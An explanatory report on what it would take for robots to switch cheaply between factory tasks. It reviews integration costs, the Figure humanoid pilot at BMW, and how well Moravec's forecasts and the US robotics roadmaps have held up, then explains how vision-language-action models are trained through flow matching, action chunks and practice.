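# Robotics roadmaps and the path from laboratory systems to general-purpose manufacturing robots

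## What is a general-purpose manufacturing robot?

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. Engineers set each one up for a particular job, which it may repeat for years. A general-purpose manufacturing robot would instead take on a new manual job when people told it or briefly showed it what to do, without needing new equipment built around it. These jobs require manipulation, the robotics term for grasping, moving, fitting and otherwise handling objects. Governments, research bodies and companies have drawn up roadmaps towards such machines, which set out the needed capabilities in order, usually with dates.

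A job at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, shows most of what a general-purpose manufacturing robot involves. A worker takes sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and sets three of them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Six-axis robot arms then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two humanoid robots from Figure AI did the loading in an 11-month pilot in 2025. Conventional robots were already doing the welding but not the loading, which has a lot to do with how they work.

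### How a conventional robot works

OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a standard industrial robot in its technical manual. A controller drives an arm, which carries a tool at its tip called an end-effector, such as a gripper or welding gun. To teach the robot a job, a programmer uses a hand-held control called a teach pendant to move the arm through the work at no more than 250 millimetres a second and store a series of positions. In automatic mode, the arm repeatedly runs through those positions at working speed. Its repeatability is how closely it returns to a stored position.

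The basic program contains only a list of positions, so if a panel lies two centimetres to the left of where it lay during teaching, the arm still welds at the old spot. Most of the equipment around the robot is there to prevent this. A fixture holds the panel still, and a feeder delivers each new part in the same pose. A fence keeps people out of the arm's path. Kawasaki Robotics' *Machine Tending* page describes two common ways to supply parts to an arm that loads a machine: trays or conveyors with fixtures, which keep the location constant, or loose bins with a camera system that finds each part. According to OSHA, the robot's motion is predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant.

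In the BMW cell, the fixture holds the parts in a constant position for the welding arms. Loading the fixture means starting with parts whose positions vary, and BMW had left that step to a person.

### What a change of product costs

The international standard definition describes an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". Read literally, that makes every factory arm general-purpose, but switching an arm to a new task is expensive.

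For *The State of Industrial Robotics*, Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020) interviewed robot makers, research institutes and large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. One large robot maker told them that robots are now inexpensive, but that integration, the work of designing, building and debugging everything around the arm, costs four to five times as much as the robot. That figure comes from one company in a set of nine interviews. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) repeats the ratio but cites it from another source, so it adds little support. It does help explain why integration is expensive. The work can take months, and one integrator finished a design only to find that the site had changed and a pole now stood in the robot's path.

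A manufacturer of power tools and appliances told Sanneman and colleagues that companies often have to redesign whole workcells around new grippers when new objects are introduced on a line, and that small changes to parts had broken one of its camera systems. The same company said many firms get rid of their robots when a line ends, and a carmaker in the study said scrapping them is often cheaper. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024) points to a reason for this. Engineers keep the program simple by designing the hardware for a specific task, which makes it less useful for the next one.

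*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) turns the problem into a formula for the smallest production run worth automating:

$$\text{minimum batch} = \frac{\text{fixed cost} + \text{cost of switching}}{\text{price} - \text{marginal cost per unit}}$$

Switching a conventional line, by the same account, takes days to weeks, so the numerator is large and only long runs pay.

The same arithmetic explains why conventional arms remain the better buy for a job that never changes. In an example with invented round numbers that excludes the purchase price of the machines, re-engineering a conventional cell for a new part costs 200,000 dollars, after which each load costs 10 cents. Adapting a flexible robot to the part costs 2,000 dollars, but the robot works more slowly, so each load costs 50 cents. The total costs are equal at 495,000 loads. A workshop with an order for 5,000 would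 pay 200,500 dollars with the conventional cell and 4,500 with the flexible robot. The conventional arm is much cheaper in the long run for a car plant that loads a fixture every 84 seconds around the clock. Such a plant passes 495,000 loads in about 16 months, and the carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study expects an installed robot to run day and night for at least seven years.

The assumption that the flexible robot is slower is reasonable. A conventional arm spends no time looking for the part, and behind a fence it can move as fast as its motors allow. Safety standards cap the speed of robots that share space with people, which one manufacturer in the interviews called "slow-motion robotics". *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional controllers with generalist learned controllers, which include vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn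 camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Conventional controllers correct the motion 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and typically repeat a position to within a millimetre. The generalist controllers issue commands 3 to 10 times a second and have shown errors of centimetres in some precision tests. Learned controllers trained on a single structured task have reached sub-millimetre precision, so the loss of precision seems to come more from training for many tasks than from learning itself.

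### General-purpose as a cost of change

For these reasons, the useful definition is economic. A robot is general-purpose to the extent that people can move it to a new manual task by instruction or brief training, without new hardware or task-specific engineering. The measure is the time, labour and money it takes to switch the robot from its old job to doing the new one at the speed and reliability the factory needs. The measure includes speed and reliability because any robot can be switched quickly and with little work if frequent failures are acceptable. The carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' interviews defined flexibility in nearly the same way, as the ability to introduce new processes on an existing line at low cost, and added that it is hard to quantify.

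Some existing products are partway to being general-purpose. In *Flexible machine tending for any workpiece*, ABB describes a cell that feeds machine tools from an ordinary conveyor, without part-specific fixtures, and says that users can program a new workpiece in a few minutes. If so, users can switch the cell to a new part with little effort, but not to a new kind of task, because it only loads machines and does a handful of related jobs such as deburring and washing. A person still has to lay the workpieces on the belt.

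Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, announced that Figure's robots would next move from the body shop to logistics, where they sort mixed components from large containers into trolleys. The task is different, but so is the robot, a successor model with new hands, touch sensors and cameras in its palms. The move therefore provides little evidence of how cheaply one machine can change jobs.

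Learned control does not eliminate the cost of change either. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) notes that each new task still requires reprogramming or new training data, which someone has to collect. Integration also involves more than programming. The carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' study warned that easy programming alone may not shorten integration, and *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of learned controllers for industry, still lists integration as a practical obstacle. Software's share of the total cost is unknown, but it matters. In the invented example above, if the flexible robot needed no new program but did need 100,000 dollars of new tooling and safety work, the conventional cell would become cheaper after 250,000 loads instead of 495,000.

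### What loading a part demands

Without a feeder to prepare the parts, a robot loading the welding fixture has to compensate for everything the feeder would have ensured. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets for this job. The target cycle time, which is the time taken to complete one unit of a repeated task, was 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot was supposed to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no human interventions.

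These requirements are stricter than they look. A ten-hour shift has time for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a 1% failure rate means about four bad loads per shift. A cycle counts only if the robot places all three parts correctly, so to keep failures to 1%, it can misplace no more than about one part in 300.

A general-purpose robot first needs perception. *Augmenting cobots for sheet-metal SMEs with 3D object recognition and localisation* (Cramer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides this into recognition, or identifying nearby workpieces, tools and machines, and localisation, or finding each one's position and orientation. In a conventional cell, the feeder determines which part arrives and how it is positioned. A robot facing a rack must work out both from camera images, even when the lighting changes.

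Next the robot has to grasp the part in a way that suits how it will be placed. Manufacturers told Sanneman and colleagues that parts slip out of grippers and that few grippers can handle a variety of parts. A gripper that works well on a panel, for example, may not work at all on a cable.

The robot then has to insert the part. Figure's robot had two seconds to place each sheet within 5 millimetres, which is a demanding speed but a generous tolerance for assembly work. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) tested a robot arm that pushed machined metal pegs into holes with clearances as small as 0.05 millimetres, a hundredth of the fixture's tolerance. For this, the arm had a touch sensor as well as cameras. The hole was also clamped in place, so even this laboratory work kept half of the old factory's predictability.

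Things still go wrong, and a person at the fixture deals with most of them almost without noticing. *FactoryBench* (2026) catalogues faults that researchers deliberately produced in peg insertion and other robot tasks, including a fixture shifted sideways without a matching change to the program, a metal screw left in the hole, and a gripper that arrives without a peg. A robot must detect that something is wrong and then respond differently to each fault. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a working solution for one such fault. The station inserts cables into a motor seat, but its cameras lack the resolution to show reliably when a cable is stuck, so the engineers put a force sensor (a load cell) under the seat. When the force gets too high, the robot draws the cable back by a random distance of 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again. This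 works, but the engineers had to anticipate the fault and add a sensor for it, which is the kind of task-specific work a general-purpose robot is meant to avoid.

The last demand is maintenance. The robot makers in the 2020 interviews aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation, and some of their arms last 80,000. Figure's robots ran for just over 1,250 hours at BMW, and the forearm was the hardware that failed most often. Figure blamed tight packaging, heat and the need for three degrees of freedom in a small space. A versatile hand and wrist have more parts that can break than a gripper that only opens and shuts.

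Success rate, the share of attempts completed without failure or human help, summarizes much of this in one number, but it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Sung and colleagues simulated factory transfers between trays, fixtures and moving conveyors, and counted a trial as a success only if every workpiece ended where it should. Five generalist controllers, trained on household tasks but not on these, each scored zero in 360 trials. A looser measure gave them 11% to 12.5%, but almost all of that came from workpieces that were already in the right slots before the robot moved.

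### Body shape and autonomy

A general-purpose robot does not need a human shape. A fixed arm, a pair of arms on a wheeled base and a humanoid could each be general-purpose, while a humanoid that repeats one programmed routine is not. The industry body IFR says that a robot with human proportions could have an advantage to the extent that workplaces suit the human body. A mobile robot also saves the cost of reinstalling it at each station, but on a flat floor wheels do this as well as legs. Hands may matter more than legs. The Chinese company UBTech sells its Walker S2 humanoid partly on its ability to walk between production lines, but a person has to change its hands or tools for different tasks, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. It therefore does not meet the definition above for those tasks.

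Autonomy is separate from versatility. Under teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, either to get work done or to record training data. A supervised robot runs alone until it needs help, and an unattended one runs with nobody standing by. ABB's loading cell can work unattended for long periods but does only a narrow job, while a teleoperated arm can be very versatile and still occupy one worker full time. Supervised robots need less labour than teleoperated ones but more than unattended ones. At 99% success and 84 seconds a cycle, the loading robot would need help about every 2 hours 20 minutes, so one person could look after many of them, though the line might have to wait each time.

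Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that control rather than hardware holds robots back, citing remote manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and have since performed surgery. This is good evidence that machines under skilled control can do skilled work, but weaker evidence about factory hardware, where a hand must also be cheap and last for years. The forearm failures at BMW suggest that factory hardware still needs work.

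Binder, like others who study fast AI-driven growth, is interested in robots because of how they could affect growth. A factory owner can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers, so beyond some point extra machines stand idle. Robots that did the work of a factory, including making robots, would remove that limit. This growth is usually measured by doubling time, the time a stock or output takes to double. Binder estimates a doubling time of roughly one year for the physical output of a fully automated economy, compared with a few decades today. Output that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, while output that doubles every 25 years grows by about 9% over the same period. But expansion could still be limited by a shortage of integrators, the workers who install robots. Some of the companies that Sanneman and colleagues interviewed already could not find enough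 of them, and if each new robot or new task continues to require months of their time, their number will limit the expansion no matter how many robots factories make.

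## What have robotics roadmaps predicted, and how well have they done?

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) set targets for reducing integration time. Engineers were to be able to set up a basic assembly operation for a new product in under 24 hours by 2018, in one eight-hour shift by 2023 and in one hour by 2028. The first two dates have passed, and switching a conventional line still takes days to weeks. If factories had met the targets on time, a shortage of integrators would matter much less.

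Forecasters have reached dates like these by different methods. Some extrapolate from one quantity that grows steadily, usually computing power, to calculate when it will reach the level a robot needs. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best known of these. Some research communities hold workshops and agree on what they expect in 5, 10 and 15 years, as the 2013 group did. Governments and industry bodies write plans that usually end in a round-numbered year and often set a goal for their region's place in the market.

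The reason a prediction missed depends partly on how it was made. If an extrapolation fails, the forecaster chose the wrong quantity or the wrong level. If a workshop's prediction fails, the participants can say that they never received the funding they asked for. A region can miss its market goal because its competitors did better, even if the robots improved exactly as planned.

### Moravec's animal minds

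Moravec wanted to know how much computing a robot would need to see and move as well as an animal. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and he had spent years programming computers to do a similar job. He set out the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written in about 2008. The retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges and movement, roughly ten times a second each, and efficient software needs at least 100 computer instructions for each check:

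$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

Moravec equated the work of 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry with 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million.

The date then depends on how fast computers improve. A home computer in 2008 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, which was too slow by a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. Moravec expected to close the gap in 20 or 30 years, which requires a doubling every 18 to 27 months. He gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual abilities. He based the earlier stages on animals with smaller brains: 20,000 MIPS for a lizard, 100,000 for a mouse and 5 million for a monkey.

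Scaling by weight relies on the questionable assumption that a gram of any brain tissue does as much computing as a gram of retina. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) used the same figure for the retina but put the whole brain at ten trillion operations a second, a tenth of his later estimate. At the rate of improvement he assumed then, a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error moves the final date by less than seven years. The dates depend much more on the assumption that programmers will reproduce an animal's skills soon after computers are powerful enough.

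Moravec revised the dates several times. Moravec (2000), in *Robots*, gave a timeline in the slides of a talk.

| Stage | Moravec, 1991 | Moravec, 2000 | Scientific American, about 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like: runs programs for most simple chores | 2000–2010 | 2020 | 2010 |
| Mouse-like: learns from good and bad results | 2010–2020 | about 2030 | no date |
| Monkey-like: rehearses tasks in simulation | 2020–2030 | no date | no date |
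| Human-like: reasons and generalizes | 2030–2040 | by mid-century | 2040 |

Moravec's predicted date for the lizard-like robot slipped from 2010 to 2020 and then returned to 2010. The 2000 talk itself gives two dates, "sometime after 2010" in the abstract and 2020 on the slide. An undated version of the same talk, Moravec's *Robots*, keeps 2020 for the lizard and adds a frog-like robot in 2015 that can do several tasks. The return to 2010 follows from the arithmetic, since home computers in 2008 were one doubling short of 20,000 MIPS, but it is hard to reconcile with the robots of the time. Moravec's own company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen machines by late 2007. They pulled loads along routes that a person had shown them and could not yet pick anything up.

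Moravec also raised his estimate of the computing power required. In 1991 he thought a billion computations a second were enough for a robot with the intelligence of a reptile. In the 2000 talk, about the same amount was enough for a guppy, and by 2008 he estimated ten billion for the guppy and twenty billion for the lizard. Computers had met the 1991 requirement around 2000, but the robot did not arrive, and he raised the requirement twentyfold. Revising an estimate after new evidence is reasonable, but if the threshold rises whenever computers reach it, the growth of computing power does little to help predict when the robot will come.

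By 2013 people had bought more than six million robot vacuum cleaners and 200,000 robot lawn mowers, each of which did one chore. No robot that could run programs for almost any chore existed in 2010 or in 2020. The Computing Community Consortium's 2020 edition of the US roadmap still described vacuum and floor cleaners as the main sellers for the home, and said the home companion robots then reaching the market were limited to a few tasks. The humanoids now in factories come closer to a general-purpose robot, though at BMW they spent 11 months on a single loading job.

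Moravec's predictions about specialized products were more accurate. In 2000 he expected that industrial vehicles that non-specialists could teach new routes would come first, followed by about 2010 by a vacuum cleaner that maps a home, recharges itself and empties its own dustbag. Both are ordinary products today, though the mass market took longer to develop than he expected.

Moravec's prediction for the mouse-like stage was only partly right. In 1991 he expected adaptive robots to find "jobs everywhere" by 2020. Robots that learn from reward existed in laboratories well before then, but they were not that widespread by 2020. The window for the monkey-like stage runs to 2030. Moravec imagined a robot practising dinner in its head before cooking it. Rehearsal in simulation is already common, although developers mostly do it on large computers before a robot starts work. The human-like robot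 is not due yet. He expected the conventional AI industry to develop reasoning separately and roboticists to add it to their robots late on. So far, reasoning has advanced much faster than manipulation.

Moravec also said it would count against his prediction if some skills still eluded robots after their computers matched a whole brain. A single high-end graphics processor now performs more than 100 trillion low-precision arithmetic operations a second. These operations are not quite equivalent to the instructions he counted, but the rate is about his figure for the brain and was reached well before 2040. Robots with access to such processors still have trouble with jobs he expected of robots with lizard-level computing power. He could fairly reply that the software needs time to catch up, but in that case computing power is no longer a guide to when the robots will arrive.

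He was also sure, much as Binder argues today, that robot bodies were not the obstacle, because arms "adequate for manual work" already existed. Robot builders have since had a good deal of trouble with grippers and forearms.

Moravec's explanation of why earlier mobile robots failed commercially has held up better than his predicted dates. Factories were eager to buy the robots but lost interest when they learned that every new route needed an experienced programmer, who was often unavailable. Moravec concluded from this history, rather than from his retina-based estimates, that a robot must be reasonably priced, run for at least six months without trouble, and not need a specialist to install it or change its routine. The last condition is close to the definition of "general-purpose" as having a low cost of change.

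### Fifteen years of US roadmaps

The US roadmaps began with a call for ideas. *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009) describes how organizers reviewed two-page proposals and brought more than 140 people from industry, national laboratories and universities to four workshops in the summer of 2008. Henrik Christensen, then at Georgia Tech, led this effort and the later editions of 2013, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The first edition had time horizons of 5, 10 and 15 years, according to the Computing Research Association.

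The 2013 edition kept the same horizons for every capability, so everything in its manufacturing chapter is due in 2018, 2023 or 2028, and nobody had to estimate separately how long robot hands or vehicles would take. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* presents the milestones as examples of what might be possible and makes the overall vision depend on "appropriate investments". The participants seem to have chosen some of the numbers loosely. For example, a manufacturing process in 2028 was to use 10% of the energy that the same process used in 2010. Melting a kilogram of metal takes a fixed minimum of energy, so better robots could not get most foundries close to that target.

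The roadmaps were also requests for money, and the first one helped secure it. In June 2011, President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative, a research programme shared by several federal agencies, which the Computing Community Consortium credits "in part" to the roadmap. By late 2016 the initiative had provided about 400 million dollars for research, according to Christensen in Xconomy's *New U.S. "Roadmap" Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016). The government has since ended the initiative. Many workshop participants worked in the field that the money would support, so they had some reason to choose milestones that sounded important and close.

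Even so, it is fair to check the dates. Christensen, Okamura and colleagues (2016), in *Next Generation Robotics*, themselves called the roadmaps a metric for measuring progress. These are some of the milestones from 2013, slightly shortened:

| Capability | By 2018 | By 2023 | By 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up basic assembly for a new product | Under 24 hours | One 8-hour shift | One hour |
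| Robot hands | Simple hands grasp objects robustly | Hands with ten or more joints do limited dexterous manipulation | Hands with nearly human touch sensing handle the objects that factory workers handle |
| Driving | Any modern town with lit, marked roads, about as safely as a person | Any city and unpaved roads | Anywhere a person can drive |

The assembly set-up milestone is easier to meet than it first looks. It covers "a specified industrial robot arm, tooling and auxiliary material handling devices", so the set-up time seems to start after somebody has chosen the equipment. That leaves out much of the design and construction of fixtures. Yet the same edition says the high cost of engineering workcells, typically several times the cost of the robot, keeps robots out of factories. The ratio was much the same in Sanneman and colleagues' interviews seven years later.

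A well-prepared demonstration could have met a narrow reading of the 2018 target, and perhaps of the 2023 one. The 2013 participants already had an example in Baxter, a $22,000 robot from Rethink Robotics that workers could program by demonstration with little or no training. But both targets failed as descriptions of what factories can normally do.

The roadmaps have kept this aim throughout. *Roadmap to the Future* (Kellett, 2009) quotes the first edition on the need for robots that suit "small runs of made-to-order products". I-Connect007's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education* reported that one of two major obstacles in manufacturing in 2016 was the lack of interfaces that workers could use with little or no training. Christensen's group wrote about customization in "lot-sizes-of-one" in 2020. The Computing Community Consortium's 2024 edition lists "Lot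 size 1 operations" and "Zero Learning Curve" among its challenges, which suggests that factories could not yet achieve either.

**Hands.** *Survey of Industrial Manipulation Technologies for Autonomous Assembly Applications* (Bostelman and Falco, February 2012) found no practical universal robot hand on the market, though simpler multi-fingered and touch-sensing grippers were available. The 2018 milestone required only simple hands that grasp reliably, and it was probably met or nearly met. By 2020 Christensen's group reported major progress in automatic object picking at several companies.

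The 2023 milestone is harder to judge because the roadmap gives no test for "limited dexterous manipulation". *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking*, from the US standards institute NIST, discusses the same milestones alongside ways to measure hand performance. The 2020 edition gives some idea of how the field saw its own position. It lists the lack of flexible grippers as a major limitation and expresses hope for research that gets closer to the dexterity of "a young child", whereas the eventual goal in 2013 was hands like a factory worker's.

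*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), written by a separate group of AI researchers, gave 2029 as the date for handling a broad range of unfamiliar objects, including soft ones and liquids. It gave 2039 for dexterous manipulation of arbitrary objects in unstructured environments. The 2039 target is harder than handling the objects found in a factory, so it does not simply postpone the 2028 milestone. Even so, the forecast for skilled robot hands went from 15 years away in the earlier roadmap to 20 years away in this one.

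The 2028 milestone also needs touch sensors nearly as dense as those in human skin. *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a review of the field's history, still gives human-like dexterity as a motivation for future work. It finds that the number of reviews grew steadily from 1980 to the mid-1990s, dropped for about 15 years in what it calls a "tactile robotics winter", and has grown at an accelerating rate since. Review counts are a better measure of researchers' attention than of robots' ability. Still, work on a sense that robots need for dexterity slowed for over a decade, and neither Moravec's curve nor a series of five-year steps includes such a slowdown.

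The driving milestone was clearly missed, because it required vehicles to drive themselves in *any* modern town. No vehicle could do that in 2018, and driverless taxi companies have since opened their services city by city.

Driving also shows why experts can be so wrong about their own field. In 1995 the experimental car Navlab V crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95% of the way, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Human drivers go about 100 million miles between fatal accidents, according to the 2020 US roadmap, and a car that needs help for one mile in 20 is far less reliable. Moravec described how engineers close that gap by fixing the most frequent failure, then finding and fixing a rarer one behind it. Each round takes longer to test because the failures come less often. Workshop participants who see the demonstration may predict from it when the product will arrive, without allowing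 for those rounds. The same thing can happen with a robot that loads a fixture correctly in nine tries out of ten when the factory needs 99 out of 100.

The most general forecast in the series has been pushed back. In 2009 the Computing Community Consortium expected robotics to affect daily life at least as much as the internet had "over the next decade or two". In 2013 Christensen predicted that robots would be as common as computers within 15 years, or by 2028, according to domain-b's *Robots to spur economy, improve quality of life, keep responders safe* (2013). The 2024 edition describes this as likely within the next decade, or by 2034. The expected wait fell from 15 years to 10 over those 11 years. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero in 2046. Two forecasts are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the stated date is many years too early.

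### Plans that count market share

Regional plans have proposed much the same technology as the research roadmaps, but with a different goal. The European industry platform EUROP published *Robotic Visions to 2020 and Beyond* (2009) two months after the first edition of the US roadmap. Kellett, who compared the two for the American robot industry's trade association, found that they largely agreed about the future, expecting robots to spread from mass production in large factories to short runs of varied products in smaller ones. They disagreed about who should lead. The Americans wanted to regain their old position and the Europeans wanted to strengthen theirs, and these goals could not both be met, however good the robots became.

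European manufacturing in 2020 did not look much like the technical forecast the roadmaps shared. The manufacturers Sanneman and colleagues interviewed were still building workcells around particular products.

The United States fell from fourth in the adoption of industrial robots in 2009 to tenth in 2024, according to the Computing Community Consortium. The Asian market had grown to five to ten times the size of the American one, and China bought 52% of all robots sold in the year before the report.

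The 2013 edition of *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* warned about foreign competition, but mostly from countries other than China, so it also failed to predict which country would matter most. It compares American spending on robotics with 100 million dollars a year in South Korea from 2002 to 2012, 600 million from the European Commission with another 900 million to follow, and 350 million over ten years in Japan. The comparison mentions China's investment in universities and research but gives no figure for robotics.

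These rankings provide little information about general-purpose robots, because a conventional welding arm and a machine that can learn a new job in an afternoon each count as one robot sold. A country could also meet a production target for humanoids even if people teleoperated all of them. Capability milestones don't show how widely robots are used, because one laboratory can meet them with one expensive machine. Forecasting how robots will affect production requires knowing how many there are, which tasks they can do at factory speed and reliability, and how much it costs to give them another task. Each of the dated plans discussed here covers at most one of these.

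### Learning and the missing milestone

Moravec did not expect robotics to rely on neural networks, as it now does. In 1991 he listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic as well-publicized fads of the 1980s. In his experience, each produced a simple showcase and then stalled on real problems. He predicted that the first universal robots would run software written for each application, and that later robots would learn mostly by adjusting choices within such programs. Vision-language-action models, today's main attempt at general-purpose control, are neural networks that learn most of their skills from examples. Moravec was right that much faster computers would matter, but he expected them to be used for running larger programs rather than for training networks.

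The 2013 chapter came closer, listing learning first among its promising research directions. It describes a method that is now familiar, in which a robot watches a person perform a task several times, then practises and compares its results with the person's. But learning is not among the chapter's nine headings with dated milestones, which range from assembly to education. By 2019, the AI researchers' roadmap described its main manipulation milestones in terms of what robots would learn to represent. The 2024 US edition gives large AI models as one of the main reasons for a new roadmap.

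This makes the record harder to use against current forecasts. The old forecasts assumed hand-written software, and a slow method's failures are weak evidence of how fast a different one will improve. For new skills, that is a good objection to the argument that today's forecasts of general abilities are probably too early because nearly all the earlier ones were. It is weaker for reliability, because a factory needs the same 99% however the controller was made, and somebody still has to find the rare failures. The assembly milestone for 2028 would test both skills and reliability, and because it has a number in it, it should be fairly easy to check. A factory would get a new product, and a robot would have to be assembling it reliably an hour later, including the time needed to make the tooling.

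## How do robots learn manual tasks in the laboratory?

A laboratory that wanted to pass the one-hour assembly test today would probably take a vision-language-action model (VLA) that a company had already trained on many other tasks, show it examples of the new task and let it practise. The laboratory would write very little code for the task itself. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works from a field that is only about four years old. Most of the recent models it compares have 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes them small compared with the leading language models.

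The company Physical Intelligence builds some of the best documented of these models. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 5 billion parameters that folds shirts, peels vegetables and makes espresso, using arms whose grippers only open and shut.

### From captions to commands

Training starts with images and text. About four billion of π0.7's five billion parameters came from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on both. The network could therefore tell a mug from a kettle and interpret a phrase such as "the fruit on the largest plate" before it had processed any robot data.

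It is unclear how much this step helps. In tests on an earlier model, π0.5, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings, and Kadam and Parsa note that its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Figure skipped this step for its latest model, Helix 2.5, and trained the model from random starting values, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026).

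The network then trains on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs the camera images and joint positions at a given moment with the commands the robot then carried out, and includes an instruction such as "open the fridge door". Training adjusts the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, given the images, joint positions and instruction. π0.7 takes up to four camera views and up to six frames from each, one second apart, so it has a few seconds of memory.

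The model outputs commands in short sequences called action chunks. A chunk from π0.7 contains 50 commands, and most of its robots execute 50 commands a second, so each chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a newer chunk. The motors therefore move smoothly even though the model produces a new plan only two or three times a second.

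Chunks also reduce the buildup of errors when a robot copies recorded movements. If a model predicts one command at a time, a small error leaves the arm in a position slightly different from any in the recordings, which makes the next prediction a little worse. Longer chunks require fewer predictions, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

A separate part of the network, the action expert, produces the chunks. It has 860 million parameters and starts untrained. Kadam and Parsa explain that adding such a part can damage what the larger network has learned about images and words. Ai and colleagues prevent this by blocking the expert's training signal from reaching the larger network, which learns from a simplified version of the commands instead.

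### How flow matching makes a movement

People can often make a movement in more than one good way, which causes problems for a network that copies them. Suppose half the operators steer the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a box and the other half steer it 10 centimetres to the right. A network that minimises its average squared error will predict the midpoint, and the gripper will hit the box.

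Flow matching, which Kadam and Parsa call the current default in the leading systems, avoids this by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards a plausible movement. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, use it for a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Let $a$ be a recorded chunk, written as a list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training blends the two in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

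$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network $v$ receives this blend, the value of $\tau$, the images, the instruction and the robot's state. Its job is to predict the direction from the random numbers to the recorded chunk, and the loss measures how far off it is:

$$\text{loss} = \left\| v(a^{\tau}, \tau, \text{images}, \text{instruction}, \text{state}) - (a - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

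In an example with a single number, an operator moved the gripper 10 millimetres to the right, and the random number is −2. With $\tau$ at 0.25, the blend of the two is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2) = 1. The correct answer is the difference between them, 10 − (−2) = 12. Training repeats this for a huge number of recordings, random draws and values of $\tau$, with extra weight on the noisier blends.

When the robot is working, it has no recorded chunk to aim for. Xiaomi's model starts from random numbers and changes them in five steps. At each step, the network computes a direction and the model moves the numbers a fifth of the full distance that way. If the network had learned the example perfectly, the model would start at −2, add 2.4 at each step and finish at 10. Faced with the box, the model would go left from some random starts and right from others, and would seldom end up in the middle.

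The first vision-language-action models (VLAs) chose each command from a fixed list of values, the way a language model chooses its next word. This method let developers reuse a language model unchanged, but it was slow and worked poorly for fast, fine movements.

### Practice and correction

A model that only copies people can at best match them, and it also copies their mistakes. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) therefore let the robot practise. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. An expert can also take over by teleoperation when something goes wrong, which gives the model an example of how to recover.

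Knowing that a five-minute attempt failed doesn't show which movement was to blame. To find out, Amin and colleagues train a second network, called a value function, to look at the scene and predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. They can then score each movement by its advantage, which in simplified form is:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{time left before} - \text{time spent} - \text{time left after}$$

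If the value function predicts 40 seconds remaining and five seconds later predicts 30, the robot has gained five seconds and the advantage is +5. If the robot drops the shirt in those five seconds and the prediction rises to 60, the advantage is −25. The developers reduce each advantage to a yes-or-no mark for "better than expected" and train the VLA on all the attempts, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, they set the mark to "yes".

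On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

π0.7 extends the idea to its whole training set. People label recordings with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and the model also receives the length of each recording. At work, the developers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near that of the fastest recordings. Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models on laundry recordings, half with labels and half without. As they added slower and sloppier recordings, the models with labels kept improving, while those without could get worse. This matters for cost, because it means that laboratories can use failed attempts they would otherwise have thrown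 away.

### Where the data comes from

Teleoperation gives the most direct recordings because they contain exactly the commands a robot needs. But each hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. Guo and colleagues note that the recordings also tend to be repetitive and to come from few places. According to Kadam and Parsa, Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data.

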